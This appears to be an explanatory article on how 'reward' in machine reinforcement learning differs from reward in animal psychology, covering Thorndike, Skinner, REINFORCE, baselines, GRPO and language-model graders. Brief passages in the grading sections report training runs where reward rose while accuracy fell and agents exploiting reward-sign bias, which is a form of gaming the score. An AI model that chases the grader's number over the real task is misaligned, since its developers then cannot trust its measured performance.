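# What "reward" means in training AI systems, and how it differs from reward in animal neuroscience

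## How a word from animal psychology entered machine learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer system improves by trial and error. Each attempt receives a score, called a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's standard textbook, defines the subject as learning what to do "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". The method has produced programs that play backgammon and Go better than the best human players, and AI companies now use it to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

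Both "reward" and "reinforcement" come from the study of animal learning. In that field, "reward" usually means something that an animal will make an effort to get, such as food. People also use the word for the brain signals that drive learning, and sometimes for pleasure. In AI training, a reward is a number in a computer program, and whether it resembles those brain signals or pleasure is an empirical question. Psychologists themselves disagreed about what "reward" meant, so it helps to start with how they used the word.

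### The law of effect

Around the turn of the twentieth century, the American psychologist Edward Thorndike shut cats in latched boxes and timed their escapes. A cat would do many useless things before it happened to work the latch. Over repeated trials, the useless movements dropped away until the cat got out about as quickly as the box allowed. Thorndike saw no reasoning in the cats and didn't think it was needed to explain the results. According to Skinner (1953), in the chapter *Operant Behavior*, Thorndike held that the opening of the door "stamped in" the behaviour that came before it.

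Thorndike called the principle the law of effect. In his 1911 wording, which Sutton and Barto reprint, an animal makes several responses to the same situation, and those accompanied or closely followed by satisfaction become more firmly connected with it. They are then more likely to recur when the situation recurs. Discomfort weakens the connection, and greater satisfaction or discomfort changes it more. The law describes how a consequence affects later behaviour, and it doesn't require the cat to foresee the open door.

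The problem with the law was the term "satisfaction". If the only evidence that a cat found something satisfying is that it repeated what it had just done, then the law means only that animals repeat what they repeat. The psychologist Ernest Hilgard replied in 1948 that Thorndike had avoided this circularity by specifying satisfying and annoying states independently of their influence on learning. Paul Meehl, who examined the dispute in 1950, pointed out that this defence relied on animals seeking some things and avoiding others, which an observer can record separately from any learning. On that reading, the law is a testable claim that the things animals seek also strengthen whatever behaviour came just before them.

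### Why Skinner preferred "reinforcement"

B. F. Skinner, the American behaviourist, wanted to do without the concept of satisfaction altogether. He replaced it with "reinforcement", a word he took from Ivan Pavlov, the Russian physiologist known for his work on conditioned reflexes in dogs. Sutton and Barto trace the word's use in animal learning to the 1927 English translation of Pavlov's monograph. Pavlov paired food with another stimulus, such as a sound, whereas Skinner used the word for cases where the food depends on something the animal does.

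In a simple demonstration, Skinner watched a hungry pigeon against a scale on the far wall of its box, picked a height that its head seldom reached, and opened a food tray whenever the head rose above it. The bird immediately began to raise its head above that height more often, and within a minute or two the head seldom dropped below it. Skinner reported only that he had made a consequence depend on a property of behaviour, and that the behaviour had then become more frequent. He would not say that the bird had learned that stretching brings food.

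On Skinner's account, a reinforcer is any event that strengthens the behaviour it follows. To test whether an event is a reinforcer, the experimenter measures how often an animal does something, makes the event depend on that behaviour, and measures again. Skinner saw nothing circular in classifying events by their effects, but he thought it was circular to then explain that an event strengthened the behaviour because it was reinforcing. He made the same objection to explaining the effect by calling the event "pleasant". If "pleasant" means that the animal approaches the thing, the approach may itself result from earlier reinforcement. Asking people how they feel does not help much either, since they sometimes describe an event as unpleasant even though it demonstrably reinforces their behaviour.

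Skinner objected to the word "reward" partly because it assumes an explanation. In *How to Teach Animals*, a 1951 piece for dog owners, he introduces food as a reward and then switches to "reinforcement", "a term which is less likely to be misunderstood". Much later he gave a second reason, in a passage of *Upon Further Reflection* posted by the B. F. Skinner Foundation (2020): calling reinforcers rewards overlooks the fact that they strengthen behaviour. "People are rewarded, but behavior is reinforced." His examples of rewards, in another extract on the same page, are the hero's medal, the student's degree and the famous person's prize, none of which depends directly on what the recipient did. A medal may be a great honour without changing the hero's habits. In the 1951 piece, by contrast, the click of a toy "cricket" is enough to shape a dog's movements once the dog has repeatedly heard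 it just before getting food. A beginner can use it to teach a dog to touch a cupboard handle with its nose in about five minutes.

Reinforcement in this sense also doesn't depend on what anyone intended. Skinner describes feeding a pigeon every fifteen seconds, regardless of what it is doing. The first delivery strengthens some accidental movement, so the bird is more likely to be making it when food next arrives. Birds on this schedule ended up hopping from foot to foot, bowing, or turning sharply to one side, though none of these movements affected when the food came.

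Skinner also refused to explain behaviour by a goal that the animal has yet to reach, which matters for how the word was later used. In his account, a man acts because of the consequences that *have followed* similar behaviour in the past, and talk of purpose is shorthand for that history. Many psychologists have since rejected this view as far too austere. But it does separate the claim that a consequence shaped a behaviour from the claim, easily confused with it, that the animal behaves that way in order to get the consequence.

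### From animals to machines

The British mathematician Alan Turing had the idea of building the law of effect into a computer almost as soon as there were computers. Barto (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning*, quotes the design of a "pleasure-pain system" from a report Turing wrote in 1948. When the machine reached a configuration for which it had no settled action, it chose an action at random and tentatively added it to its instructions. A pain stimulus cancelled all the tentative entries, and a pleasure stimulus made them permanent.

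Two years later, in his paper on whether machines can think, Turing (1950) proposed building a program that resembled a child's mind and then educating it. Teachers use punishments and rewards, so he defined both for a machine. A reward signal makes the events that led up to it more likely to happen again, and a punishment signal makes the events shortly before it unlikely to be repeated. He added, "These definitions do not presuppose any feelings on the part of the machine". His definition of reward is very close to Skinner's definition of a reinforcer, since both refer only to what becomes more frequent, but Turing used the everyday word that Skinner was trying to get rid of.

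Turing had tried teaching a child machine with rewards and punishments. It learned a few things, but he thought his teaching too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. He also argued that, roughly speaking, if a teacher has no other way to communicate, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, "would probably feel very sore indeed" by the end, he wrote. He therefore wanted a second, "unemotional" channel through which the teacher could give instructions in some language.

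For his 1954 doctoral dissertation, Marvin Minsky, later a founder of artificial intelligence, built an analogue learning machine with components meant to resemble the modifiable connections between brain cells. He called the components Stochastic Neural-Analog Reinforcement Calculators, a name that included Skinner's term "reinforcement". *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (Barto, 2012) lists a 1961 paper by Minsky among the early uses of the phrase "reinforcement learning" for a kind of machine learning. Minsky's paper also named the credit assignment problem, which the field still faces. A program that plays draughts makes dozens of moves before it wins or loses. It has to use that single result to strengthen or weaken particular moves, but the result doesn't show which moves contributed to it.

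Few people worked on the idea over the next two decades. Barto recalls that early builders of neural networks spoke of trial and error, although their machines in fact learned from correct answers supplied in advance. His own interest began in the late 1970s with a project to assess the physiologist Harry Klopf's hypothesis that single neurons are hedonists, each working to maximise a local analogue of pleasure. The modern field grew partly out of that project, so the language of pleasure that Skinner had tried to expel was present at the field's revival, at least as an analogy.

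The title of the field's textbook is therefore likely to mislead psychologists, who, Barto notes, do not use the phrase "reinforcement learning". Skinner had ruled out goals as explanations, but Sutton and Barto write that "All reinforcement learning agents have explicit goals". The textbook also uses "reward" to mean a number, where a psychologist would expect a pellet of food. Barto thinks "reward signal" is a better name for the number, because neuroscientists already distinguish rewards, which are things in the world, from the signals the brain produces in response to them. His advice is sound, although much of the technical literature still uses "reward".

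### The basic vocabulary

In reinforcement learning, an *agent* is whatever learns and makes decisions, and the *environment* is everything outside it that it interacts with. Haas notes in *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers, that even parts of an agent's own body often count as environment. An *action* is any choice the designers want the agent to learn to make. A *policy* is the rule that turns a situation into an action or, more often, into a probability for each available action. Sutton and Barto compare it to what psychologists call a set of stimulus–response associations. For a chatbot, the situation is the text so far, the action is the next word or piece of a word, and the policy gives a probability to each possible one.

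In a modern system the policy is usually a neural network, a large web of simple units that pass numbers to one another. Each connection has a *weight*, a number that sets how strongly one unit influences the next. Large language models have billions of weights. Training changes them, usually by using the *gradient*, which measures how steeply a chosen quantity, such as the probability of a particular answer, would rise or fall if each weight were increased slightly. A *gradient update* then adjusts all the weights by a small amount to move that quantity in the desired direction. After many thousands of updates, the model can give quite different answers to the same question.

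Supervised learning and reinforcement learning differ in the information they provide for each update. In *supervised learning*, each training example includes the correct response. Suppose a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 2 per cent when someone asks for the capital of Australia. If the example is labelled "Canberra", a single update can raise that probability directly, whatever the model would have said. In reinforcement learning, the model has to answer first. If it answers "Sydney", it scores 0, which doesn't indicate what a better answer would have been. At 2 per cent, it will take fifty attempts, on average, to produce "Canberra" and get a score of 1 that the algorithm can use.

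Scores give a system less information than correct answers do, so they are a poor way to teach it capital cities. Their advantage, which Barto stresses, is that whoever or whatever assigns them need not know the right answer. A film critic can pan a film without knowing how to make a better one, and could even judge it by its effect on an audience without watching it. A program can likewise check that software runs correctly without containing a correct version to copy. Barto describes this as a contrast between instruction and selection. Labels specify the output the system should have produced, whereas rewards select among outputs it has already produced. A model can't earn a score for an answer it never tries, just as Skinner could not have fed his pigeon for raising its head if it had never done so.

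Language models learn from both examples and rewards. Developers first *pretrain* a model by running it on an enormous amount of text and adjusting its weights so that it predicts each next word, or piece of a word, more accurately. This is learning from examples, because the text itself supplies the correct answers. Rewards usually come later, when the model writes its own answers and the developers score them.

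Turing defined a reward signal as one that makes the events leading up to it more likely to recur, and that definition covers the later stage well enough. It leaves open nearly everything else the word suggests, including how the number changes a network's weights and how that compares with what food, or a burst of activity in certain brain cells, does in an animal. It also leaves open whether a system trained on such numbers for a long time comes to pursue the number, the task the number was supposed to measure, or something else.

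## The reward signal as a number in an update rule

In Sutton and Barto's definition of reinforcement learning, the *reward signal* is a single number, written R, which can be positive, negative or zero. At each step, the agent receives a description of its situation, or *state*, and takes an action. One step later, the environment supplies a new state and the reward signal. States and actions can be as complicated as the designers like. For a vat of bacteria that makes a useful chemical, the state might be a long list of sensor readings and ingredients, and the action a target temperature and stirring rate. The reward is still one number, such as the rate at which the vat makes the chemical.

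The *reward function* is the rule or program that produces the number. For a robot arm that moves objects, it might give +1 for each object the arm picks up and places, and subtract a little at every moment for jerky movement. This computation counts as part of the environment, as does the robot's body. Sutton and Barto explain that the reward defines the task, so the agent must not be able to change it at will. The agent may still know exactly how the rule works.

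An action can pay off long after the agent takes it, so most algorithms work with the *return*, the sum of the rewards from a given moment to the end of the episode. (An episode is one complete attempt, such as a game or a trip through a maze.) Later rewards often count for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here γ (gamma), the discount rate, is a number between 0 and 1. In one of Sutton and Barto's exercises, γ is 0.5 and the rewards are −1, 2, 6, 3 and 2, so the return is −1 + 1 + 1.5 + 0.375 + 0.125 = 2. Jensen's *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) offers three readings of γ. The agent may value near rewards more than distant ones, or there may be a fixed chance, 1 − γ, that the episode ends at each step. The discount may also be only a way to make learning less noisy. Jensen thinks this last reading fits best with common practice, since researchers usually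 drop the discount when they test a trained agent.

The *value* of a state, written V, is the average return that a given policy would get starting from that state. Jensen illustrates it with a small grid where the agent gets −100 for walking off a cliff, +50 for reaching a goal and −1 on any other square. For a policy that moves at random, squares near the cliff have a low value even when they are close to the goal, because the agent often falls. For the best policy, all the squares have a high value. Value therefore depends on the agent's policy as well as its state. The environment supplies rewards, but an algorithm has to learn values from experience, and its estimates can be wrong.

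### From a score to a change in the weights

The simplest case is a task that ends after one action. The policy has a set of weights, θ (theta), and gives each action a probability, π(a). If action a earns q(a) on average, the policy's average reward is the sum of π(a)q(a) over all the actions. The designer wants to change θ so that this average rises, and the gradient, written ∇, gives the direction:

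∇(average reward) = Σ q(a) · ∇π(a)

The trouble is that nobody knows q(a). The algorithm gets a reward only for the action the policy actually took. A little algebra gets round this. Multiplying and dividing each term by π(a) leaves the sum unchanged:

∇(average reward) = Σ π(a) · q(a) · ∇π(a)/π(a)

Because each term now includes the factor π(a), the sum is an average over actions in the proportions in which the policy picks them. To estimate it, the algorithm can let the policy act, note the action A and the reward R, and make this update:

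θ ← θ + α · R · ∇π(A)/π(A)

The arrow means "becomes", and the step size α (alpha) is a small positive number. The fraction is a list of numbers, one for each weight, and together they give the direction that makes A more probable. (Textbooks often write it as ∇ ln π(A).) R sets how far the weights move in that direction, and a negative R moves them the opposite way.

Dividing by π(A) corrects for how often the policy selects each action. If the policy selects one action nine times as often as another, that action gets nine times as many updates. Without the division, the extra updates could lead the policy to settle on that action even if it earned less reward.

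Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, named this family of algorithms REINFORCE, an acronym for "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility". This is the update rule in words. The factor is α, the offset reinforcement is the reward minus a baseline, and the eligibility is the fraction. Williams proved that when all the weights share one step size, the average update is exactly proportional to the gradient of expected reward. A single update may still point the wrong way, because the policy happened to try a poor action or a good action happened to turn out badly.

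In longer episodes, the return G takes the place of R. Williams also gave a version for episodes with a single reward at the end. The algorithm adds up the fractions for all the steps and multiplies the total by that reward. If a chatbot writes a 300-word answer and gets a score of 1, this update pushes towards every word, including any mistake corrected later in the answer. This is Minsky's credit assignment problem again. The algorithm does not solve it for any one answer, but relies on helpful words appearing in high-scoring answers more often than useless words do.

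### Two actions, worked through

About the smallest policy one can train has two actions, A and B, and two weights, x and y. The probability of A is

π(A) = exp(x) / (exp(x) + exp(y))

where exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. When both weights are 0, each action has a probability of 0.5. Sutton and Barto call such weights *preferences* and point out that they do not stand for amounts of reward. Adding 1,000 to both of them would leave the probabilities exactly as they were.

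Suppose the policy picks A and gets a reward of 1, and the step size is 0.4. For this policy, ∇π(A)/π(A) is 0.5 for x and −0.5 for y. So x rises by 0.4 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.2, y falls by the same amount, and the probability of A rises from 0.5 to about 0.60.

In practice, most algorithms first subtract a *baseline*, b, from the reward:

θ ← θ + α · (R − b) · ∇π(A)/π(A)

The baseline is often a running average of earlier rewards, but it can be any number that does not depend on the action the policy has just taken. Because the probabilities add up to 1, raising some must lower others, and subtracting the same b for every action does not change the average update. In a single update, however, the baseline can determine whether the probability of the chosen action rises or falls. The table shows what happens after the policy picks A, with the same step size and starting point each time.

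| Reward for A | Baseline | Reward minus baseline | New probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| −1 | −2 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.40 |

A reward of 1 changes nothing when the baseline is also 1. With a baseline of −2, a reward of −1 strengthens A as much as a reward of +1 did with no baseline, because −1 is 1 higher than the baseline. In the last row, a reward of zero makes A less likely because the usual result was better.

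Although the baseline cancels out on average, it reduces the noise in individual updates. Suppose action A always gives a reward of 4 and action B always gives 5. Without a baseline, a single choice of A raises its probability from 0.5 to 0.83, although A is the worse action. A single choice of B would have raised B's probability to 0.88, so B should win in the end, but unlucky early choices can move the policy a long way in the wrong direction. With a baseline of 4.5, choosing A lowers its probability to 0.45, and choosing B raises B's to 0.55. Either way the policy moves towards B, and the average change in the weights is the same as before. Sutton and Barto tested this with ten actions whose average rewards lay around 4, and their algorithm did significantly worse without a baseline.

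Williams had no mathematical grounds for preferring one baseline to another, but he reported a general belief that comparing rewards with an estimate based on past experience works better. When companies train language models, they often use the average score of several answers to the same prompt as the baseline. The difference between an answer's score and the baseline is called the *advantage*.

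### The reward signal and the reinforcement signal

The number that changed the policy in the table was the reward minus the baseline. Sutton and Barto call this kind of number the *reinforcement signal*, which they define as the number that multiplies a vector (a list of numbers, such as the fraction above) to determine how the weights change. They distinguish it from the reward signal, which helps define the problem the agent has to solve. The two signals are the same when the baseline is 0, but they have opposite signs in the third row of the table. So a positive reward for some behaviour during training does not imply that training made the behaviour more common, because that also depends on the baseline.

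Sutton and Barto use "reinforcement" more broadly than psychologists do, to cover weakening behaviour as well as strengthening it, so the signal can be negative. A negative reinforcement signal in a computer makes the behaviour less frequent. Skinner, by contrast, used *negative reinforcement* to mean that behaviour becomes more frequent because it removes something unpleasant, as when a rat presses a lever more often because pressing turns off a shock.

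REINFORCE has to wait for the end of the episode before it can calculate the return. *Temporal-difference learning* avoids the wait by comparing one prediction with the next. Its reinforcement signal is the temporal-difference error, written δ (delta):

δ = R + γV(next) − V(now)

V(now) is the return the algorithm predicted before the step, and R + γV(next) is its revised estimate one step later. A positive δ means that the step turned out better than predicted, so the algorithm raises V(now) a little. In *actor–critic* methods, one part of the system, the critic, learns the values, and the other, the actor, learns the policy. The actor's update also uses δ, in place of R − b, so the reward is only one of three terms in the reinforcement signal.

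One of Sutton and Barto's examples is a random walk along a row of five squares. It starts in the middle and moves left or right with equal probability at each step. Leaving the row at the right-hand end gives a reward of 1, and every other step gives 0. With no discount, the value of a square is the probability of eventually leaving on the right, which is 1/6 for the leftmost square, 3/6 for the middle one and 5/6 for the rightmost. Once the algorithm has learned these values, a step from the middle to the right gives δ = 0 + 4/6 − 3/6 = 1/6, although no reward has arrived. When the walk leaves on the right, the reward is 1, but the prediction was already 5/6, so δ is again only 1/6. If the prediction had been 1, the reward would have produced no reinforcement. Many of the brain's dopamine neurons appear to respond similarly.

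Another of Sutton and Barto's examples shows how far the technical meaning of "reward" can be from the ordinary one. A driver leaving the office expects to be home in 30 minutes. Five minutes later, at the car, it is raining and the driver expects the rest of the trip to take 35 minutes. Sutton and Barto treat the elapsed minutes as the rewards, so the prediction error is δ = 5 + 35 − 30 = 10. A clear run on the motorway then gives an error of −5, a slow truck gives +5, and the stretch to the driver's own street gives +3. The last three minutes go exactly as predicted. The errors add up to 13, the difference between the 43 minutes the trip took and the original estimate of 30. Minutes can serve as rewards here because the task is only to predict a total, and R is whatever quantity is being added up. Sutton and Barto note that they would have made the minutes negative if the aim had been to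 get home quickly.

Temporal-difference methods "learn a guess from a guess", as the textbook puts it, so an error in one prediction can spread to earlier predictions. REINFORCE with a baseline avoids this bias, but its updates are noisier and it tends to learn slowly.

### When adding a constant changes the task

A baseline can absorb a general rise or fall in rewards, but adding the same constant to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged only in some tasks. If every episode lasts exactly ten steps, adding 3 to every reward adds 30 to every undiscounted return, so the best policy stays the best. The same holds for a task that never ends, as long as later rewards count for less. Adding c to every reward then raises every value by c/(1 − γ), so with γ at 0.9, one extra point per step makes every state worth 10 more. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) states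 more generally that adding a constant does not change which policies are best if, from any given state, all possible continuations have the same length.

Adding a constant to every reward can change which behavior is best when the agent can decide how long the episode lasts. Designers often give −1 for every step in a maze, so that leaving quickly is best. An agent that escapes in 10 steps gets −10, and one that takes 100 steps gets −100. If someone adds 2 to every reward, the same two agents get +10 and +100, and the best policy is never to leave. Subtracting a baseline from the return does not fix this, because the constant has raised the longer episode's return by 200 and the shorter one's by only 20.

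*DERAIL* (2020), a set of small test tasks for learning algorithms, includes a pair that isolates this effect. In both tasks, the agent can go back and forth between two states until time runs out, or move to a third state and end the episode early. In one task every reward is +1, so the agent should continue as long as possible. In the other every reward is −1, so the agent should stop at once. The pair is meant to catch algorithms with a built-in bias towards long or short episodes, because such algorithms can look deceptively good on any task where the bias helps.

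This bias also shows up in more realistic training. In generative adversarial imitation learning, the reward comes from a second network, which scores how closely the agent's behaviour resembles an expert's. Designers can convert that score into rewards that are always positive or always negative. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) compared the options in several simulated tasks. With positive rewards, the agents failed every task, and their episodes always ran to the time limit. Negative rewards worked better where the only way to end an episode was to complete the task. In a task called GoToDoor, though, negative rewards led to a lower success rate because agents ended episodes early without completing the task. An agent that stays in a maze forever may therefore be doing so because its designers chose the wrong sign for the reward,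 rather than because it is attached to the maze.

A related problem arises when an algorithm infers a reward function from people's choices between short clips of behaviour. If the clips are all the same length, adding a constant to every reward changes the total for both clips in a pair by the same amount, so the choices cannot reveal the right constant. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* points out that the choice between such reward functions is then arbitrary, even though it can determine whether the agent tries to prolong the episode or end it early. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes one remedy, which is to treat the end of an episode as a state that leads only to itself and always gives a reward of 0. Including steps in this state in the training data gives the algorithm a fixed zero point, so it can compare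 continuing with stopping.

The sign of a reward therefore means little on its own. Sutton and Barto describe two ways to reward balancing a pole on a moving cart. One gives +1 for every step that the pole stays up. The other treats balancing as a task that never ends, discounts later rewards, and gives −1 for each fall and 0 the rest of the time. In both cases, the best policy is to keep the pole up for as long as possible. A reward function that looks sensible can still fail. In another of their examples, a robot in a maze gets +1 for escaping and 0 otherwise, with no discount. The return is 1 however long the escape takes, so the robot has no incentive to hurry.

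Adding a constant to every reward can affect whether an algorithm finds the best policy, even when it doesn't change which policy is best. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022) explains this in terms of the network's initial value predictions. Subtracting enough from every reward makes the true values lower than those predictions. Actions the agent hasn't tried then look better than they are, so it tries them. Adding a large enough constant has the opposite effect, and the agent tends to stick with actions it has already tried.

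*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) found a large effect of this kind. The researchers trained an agent to adjust the settings of a search program, and added or subtracted 1, 3 or 5 from every reward. All the negative shifts beat the positive ones, and on problems above size 50 the positive shifts failed completely. The researchers were testing whether the shifts improved exploration. But if a run ends as soon as the search succeeds, adding a positive constant also rewards the agent for searching slowly, so exploration may not be the whole explanation.

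### Whether the policy receives the number

The REINFORCE update does not require the policy to receive the reward as an input. In the two-action example, the training program used a reward of 1 and a baseline of 0 to change the weights to 0.2 and −0.2. A reward of −1 with a baseline of −2 would have produced the same weights, so the weights do not show which reward was used. In Williams's networks, every unit receives the reward signal, but it uses the signal to adjust its weights and takes its ordinary input from other units or the environment. A chatbot's score usually comes after the answer is complete, too late to be part of the input, and the training program uses it to change the weights. After training, the developers can switch off the reward function without changing how the chatbot answers.

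Some systems do calculate expected rewards when they act. *Q-learning*, which Jensen describes as a common model of animal behaviour, estimates the return for each action in each state. It can then choose the action with the highest estimate, although designers usually add some random choices so that it keeps exploring. These estimates remain part of the finished system, and changing them would change its choices. Designers can also give a policy its latest reward as an input. In *meta-reinforcement learning*, which Jensen discusses as a model of part of the brain's frontal cortex, they typically train a network on many related tasks, with its previous action and reward among its inputs. After training, the network can adapt to a new task of the same kind without further changes to its weights. For such a network, the reward is information about the situation as well as a number in the training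 program.

All of these methods can be *model-free*, meaning they learn without predicting how the environment will respond to each action. (Williams thought "non-model-based" might describe his algorithms better than "simple", the word in his title.) A *model-based* method uses such predictions. In Sutton and Barto's definition, a model takes a state and an action and predicts the next state and reward. *Planning* is any computation that uses the model to produce or improve a policy. A planner can compare two routes through a maze by adding up the rewards it predicts along each, without taking either.

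Sutton and Barto tested the difference in a maze with 47 squares, where reaching the goal gave a reward of 1 and every other step gave 0. One program learned only from its actual steps. Others, using a method called Dyna-Q, also recorded what had followed each action and practised on those records between steps. The program without practice needed about 25 trips to the goal to find a near-optimal route. Programs with five practice updates after each real step needed about five trips, and those with fifty needed three. Without practice, each trip improved the policy at only about one more square, working back from the goal. With practice, the effect of the goal's reward could spread across most of the maze during the second trip.

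A planner depends on its predictions, so it makes different mistakes from a model-free learner. In another maze, a shortcut opened after 3,000 steps. The ordinary Dyna-Q program never used it, because its model predicted that there was no way through, and the more the program planned, the less likely it became to explore and find the shortcut. A modified version, Dyna-Q+, found it. When Dyna-Q+ planned, it added a bonus to the predicted reward for any action it had not tried for a long time, and the bonus grew with the square root of the time since the last attempt. The bonus existed only in the program's simulated experience and was never part of the reward from the environment, but it changed where the program went.

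The two kinds of system also respond differently when the reward itself changes. If reaching the goal in a maze now subtracts a point instead of adding one, a planner that has the new value can immediately calculate that it should avoid the goal. A policy trained with REINFORCE has to keep reaching the goal and losing points until the updates have changed its weights, and if training has already finished, it will keep going there indefinitely. Sutton and Barto think people have exaggerated the contrast between trial-and-error learning and planning, and Dyna-Q combines the two by applying the same update rule to real and simulated steps.

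The label "model-free" describes the training algorithm. Its update rule doesn't require a network to predict the consequences of its actions, but a large network may still learn to predict them, including which actions will score well, if doing so increases its reward.

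## Where the reward comes from when language models are trained

A step of reinforcement learning on a language model starts with a prompt. Suppose the prompt asks how many whole numbers n greater than 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. (The answer is 7, because n can be any divisor of 24 except 1.) The model writes several answers, say eight. The answers differ because the model picks each *token*, a word or piece of a word, at random according to the probabilities it assigns. A *grader*, here a short program, then scores each answer 1 if its final number is 7 and 0 if it isn't. The training program compares the eight scores, works out an advantage for each answer, and changes the weights so that tokens in the better answers become more probable and those in the worse answers less probable.

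Real training does this for many prompts at once. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) used batches of 128 prompts with 16 answers each, or 2,048 graded answers per batch. The training program often makes several small updates from one batch, and *clipping* limits their combined effect. With a typical setting, once a token in a high-scoring answer has become 20 per cent more probable than it was when the model wrote it, the updates stop using that answer to raise the token's probability.

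Many developers also penalise the model for drifting too far from where it started. They keep a frozen copy of the starting model and compare the probabilities that the two models give to each answer. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, write the quantity to maximise as the average of

score − β · ln(π(answer) / π_start(answer))

where β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty. An answer that the model now gives twice as often as it did at the start loses 0.69β. The best policy under this formula multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(score/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Take two answers that were equally likely at the start and score 1 and 0. With β at 0.5, the best policy gives the higher-scoring answer only 88 per cent of the time. With β at 0.1, it does so more than 99.99 per cent of the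 time. A model trained with a strong penalty is therefore not supposed to get the highest score it can. According to *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025), though, many implementations set β to zero, as Chen and colleagues did.

### What the scores measure

When no program can check an answer, the usual grader is a *reward model*, a second network that predicts which answers people prefer. Annotators look at two answers to the same prompt and choose one. Developers then train the network to give each answer a score, r, so that this formula fits the annotators' choices as well as possible:

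P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If A scores 1 point more than B, the formula gives A a 73 per cent chance of being preferred. A lead of 2 points raises that to 88 per cent. Only the difference matters, so a score of 3 on its own doesn't mean an answer is good.

The score predicts what the annotators would have chosen, and their choices depend on what they noticed as well as on what they value. Dou and colleagues point out that annotators apply different standards, that good comparisons are expensive to collect, and that reward models often do badly on answers unlike those in their training data. Their alternative, POLAR, scores an answer by comparing it with a reference answer. They first train the network to recognise whether two answers came from the same model, which needs no human labels, and then adjust it using human rankings. On science and technical tasks, POLAR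 picked the preferred answer 81.0 per cent of the time, against 54.8 per cent for a leading earlier reward model.

For mathematics and programming, developers can often replace the reward model with a direct check, a method called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR. A maths grader compares the final answer with the known one. A coding grader runs the model's program against *unit tests*, which check its output for particular inputs. These graders are more exact than a reward model, but they miss any error they don't check for. A correct final answer reached through two mistakes that cancel out gets full marks, and so does a program that fails only on inputs nobody tested. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) mentions a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

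Essays, translations and advice rarely have one correct answer for a program to match, so developers can ask another language model to grade them. The grading model often uses a *rubric*, a list of criteria such as "mentions the main side effects" or "tells the reader when to see a doctor". It decides which criteria an answer meets, and the points for those criteria are added up to give the score. The score therefore depends on how the grading model interprets the criteria. Dou and colleagues warn that language models used as graders bring their own biases and frequently give unreliable scores. A detailed rubric leaves less room for those biases, but an answer can still meet every criterion and be bad for a reason the rubric doesn't list.

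### Eight answers, scored 1 or 0

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, introduced a widely used way of turning scores into advantages in 2024. Actor–critic methods need a second network to predict the return, and for a language model that network can be about as large as the model itself. *Group relative policy optimization*, or GRPO, does without it. The average score of the answers to the same prompt serves as the baseline, and the program then divides by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are:

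advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose two of the eight answers about 2²⁴ are correct. The mean reward is 2/8, or 0.25, so the correct answers are 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below. The average squared difference is (2 × 0.5625 + 6 × 0.0625)/8 = 0.1875, and its square root, 0.433, is the standard deviation. This is the population version, which divides by 8 where the sample version would divide by 7. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) gives the population formula in full. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58.

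| Correct answers out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

In the last row, every answer earns the maximum reward. Each score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the reward doesn't change the weights, though the drift penalty still might. The same happens when all eight answers are wrong. Prompts that are much too easy or much too hard therefore waste computing time, a weakness of GRPO that *RePO* (2025) also describes. A reward of 1 has the most effect when only one of the eight answers earns it.

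Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the rewards. If the grader gave 100 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, or −1 and −3, the advantages with two correct answers would still be +1.73 and −0.58. A developer who wanted correct answers to matter more could not achieve this by raising the reward for them, at least when the grader scores only correctness.

Some variants drop the division. In Dr. GRPO, for example, the advantages with two correct answers are +0.75 and −0.25. The division enlarges advantages most when nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong, so it gives those prompts more influence.

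A separate dispute concerns answer length. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so it does no more than REINFORCE to solve the credit assignment problem. The original formula then divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens. *Klear-Reasoner* presents this as a way to give long and short answers equal weight. But it also means that each token in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens is penalized a tenth as much as each token in a wrong answer of 100 tokens, which favors longer wrong answers. Verma credits Dr. GRPO with finding and removing this length bias.

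### Whether a model "gets" its reward

As with REINFORCE, the scores go to the training program, not to the model. *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people who overlook this reason wrongly about AI. According to the post, ordinary reinforcement learning gives the model nothing like the biscuit in the simple explanation one might give to one's parents, where a dog gets a biscuit for sitting, likes it, and learns to sit to get more. If the model were conscious, it would wake up with no memories, take some actions and suddenly fall unconscious. It would then wake up again with no memories, slightly altered so that it took some actions more readily than before.

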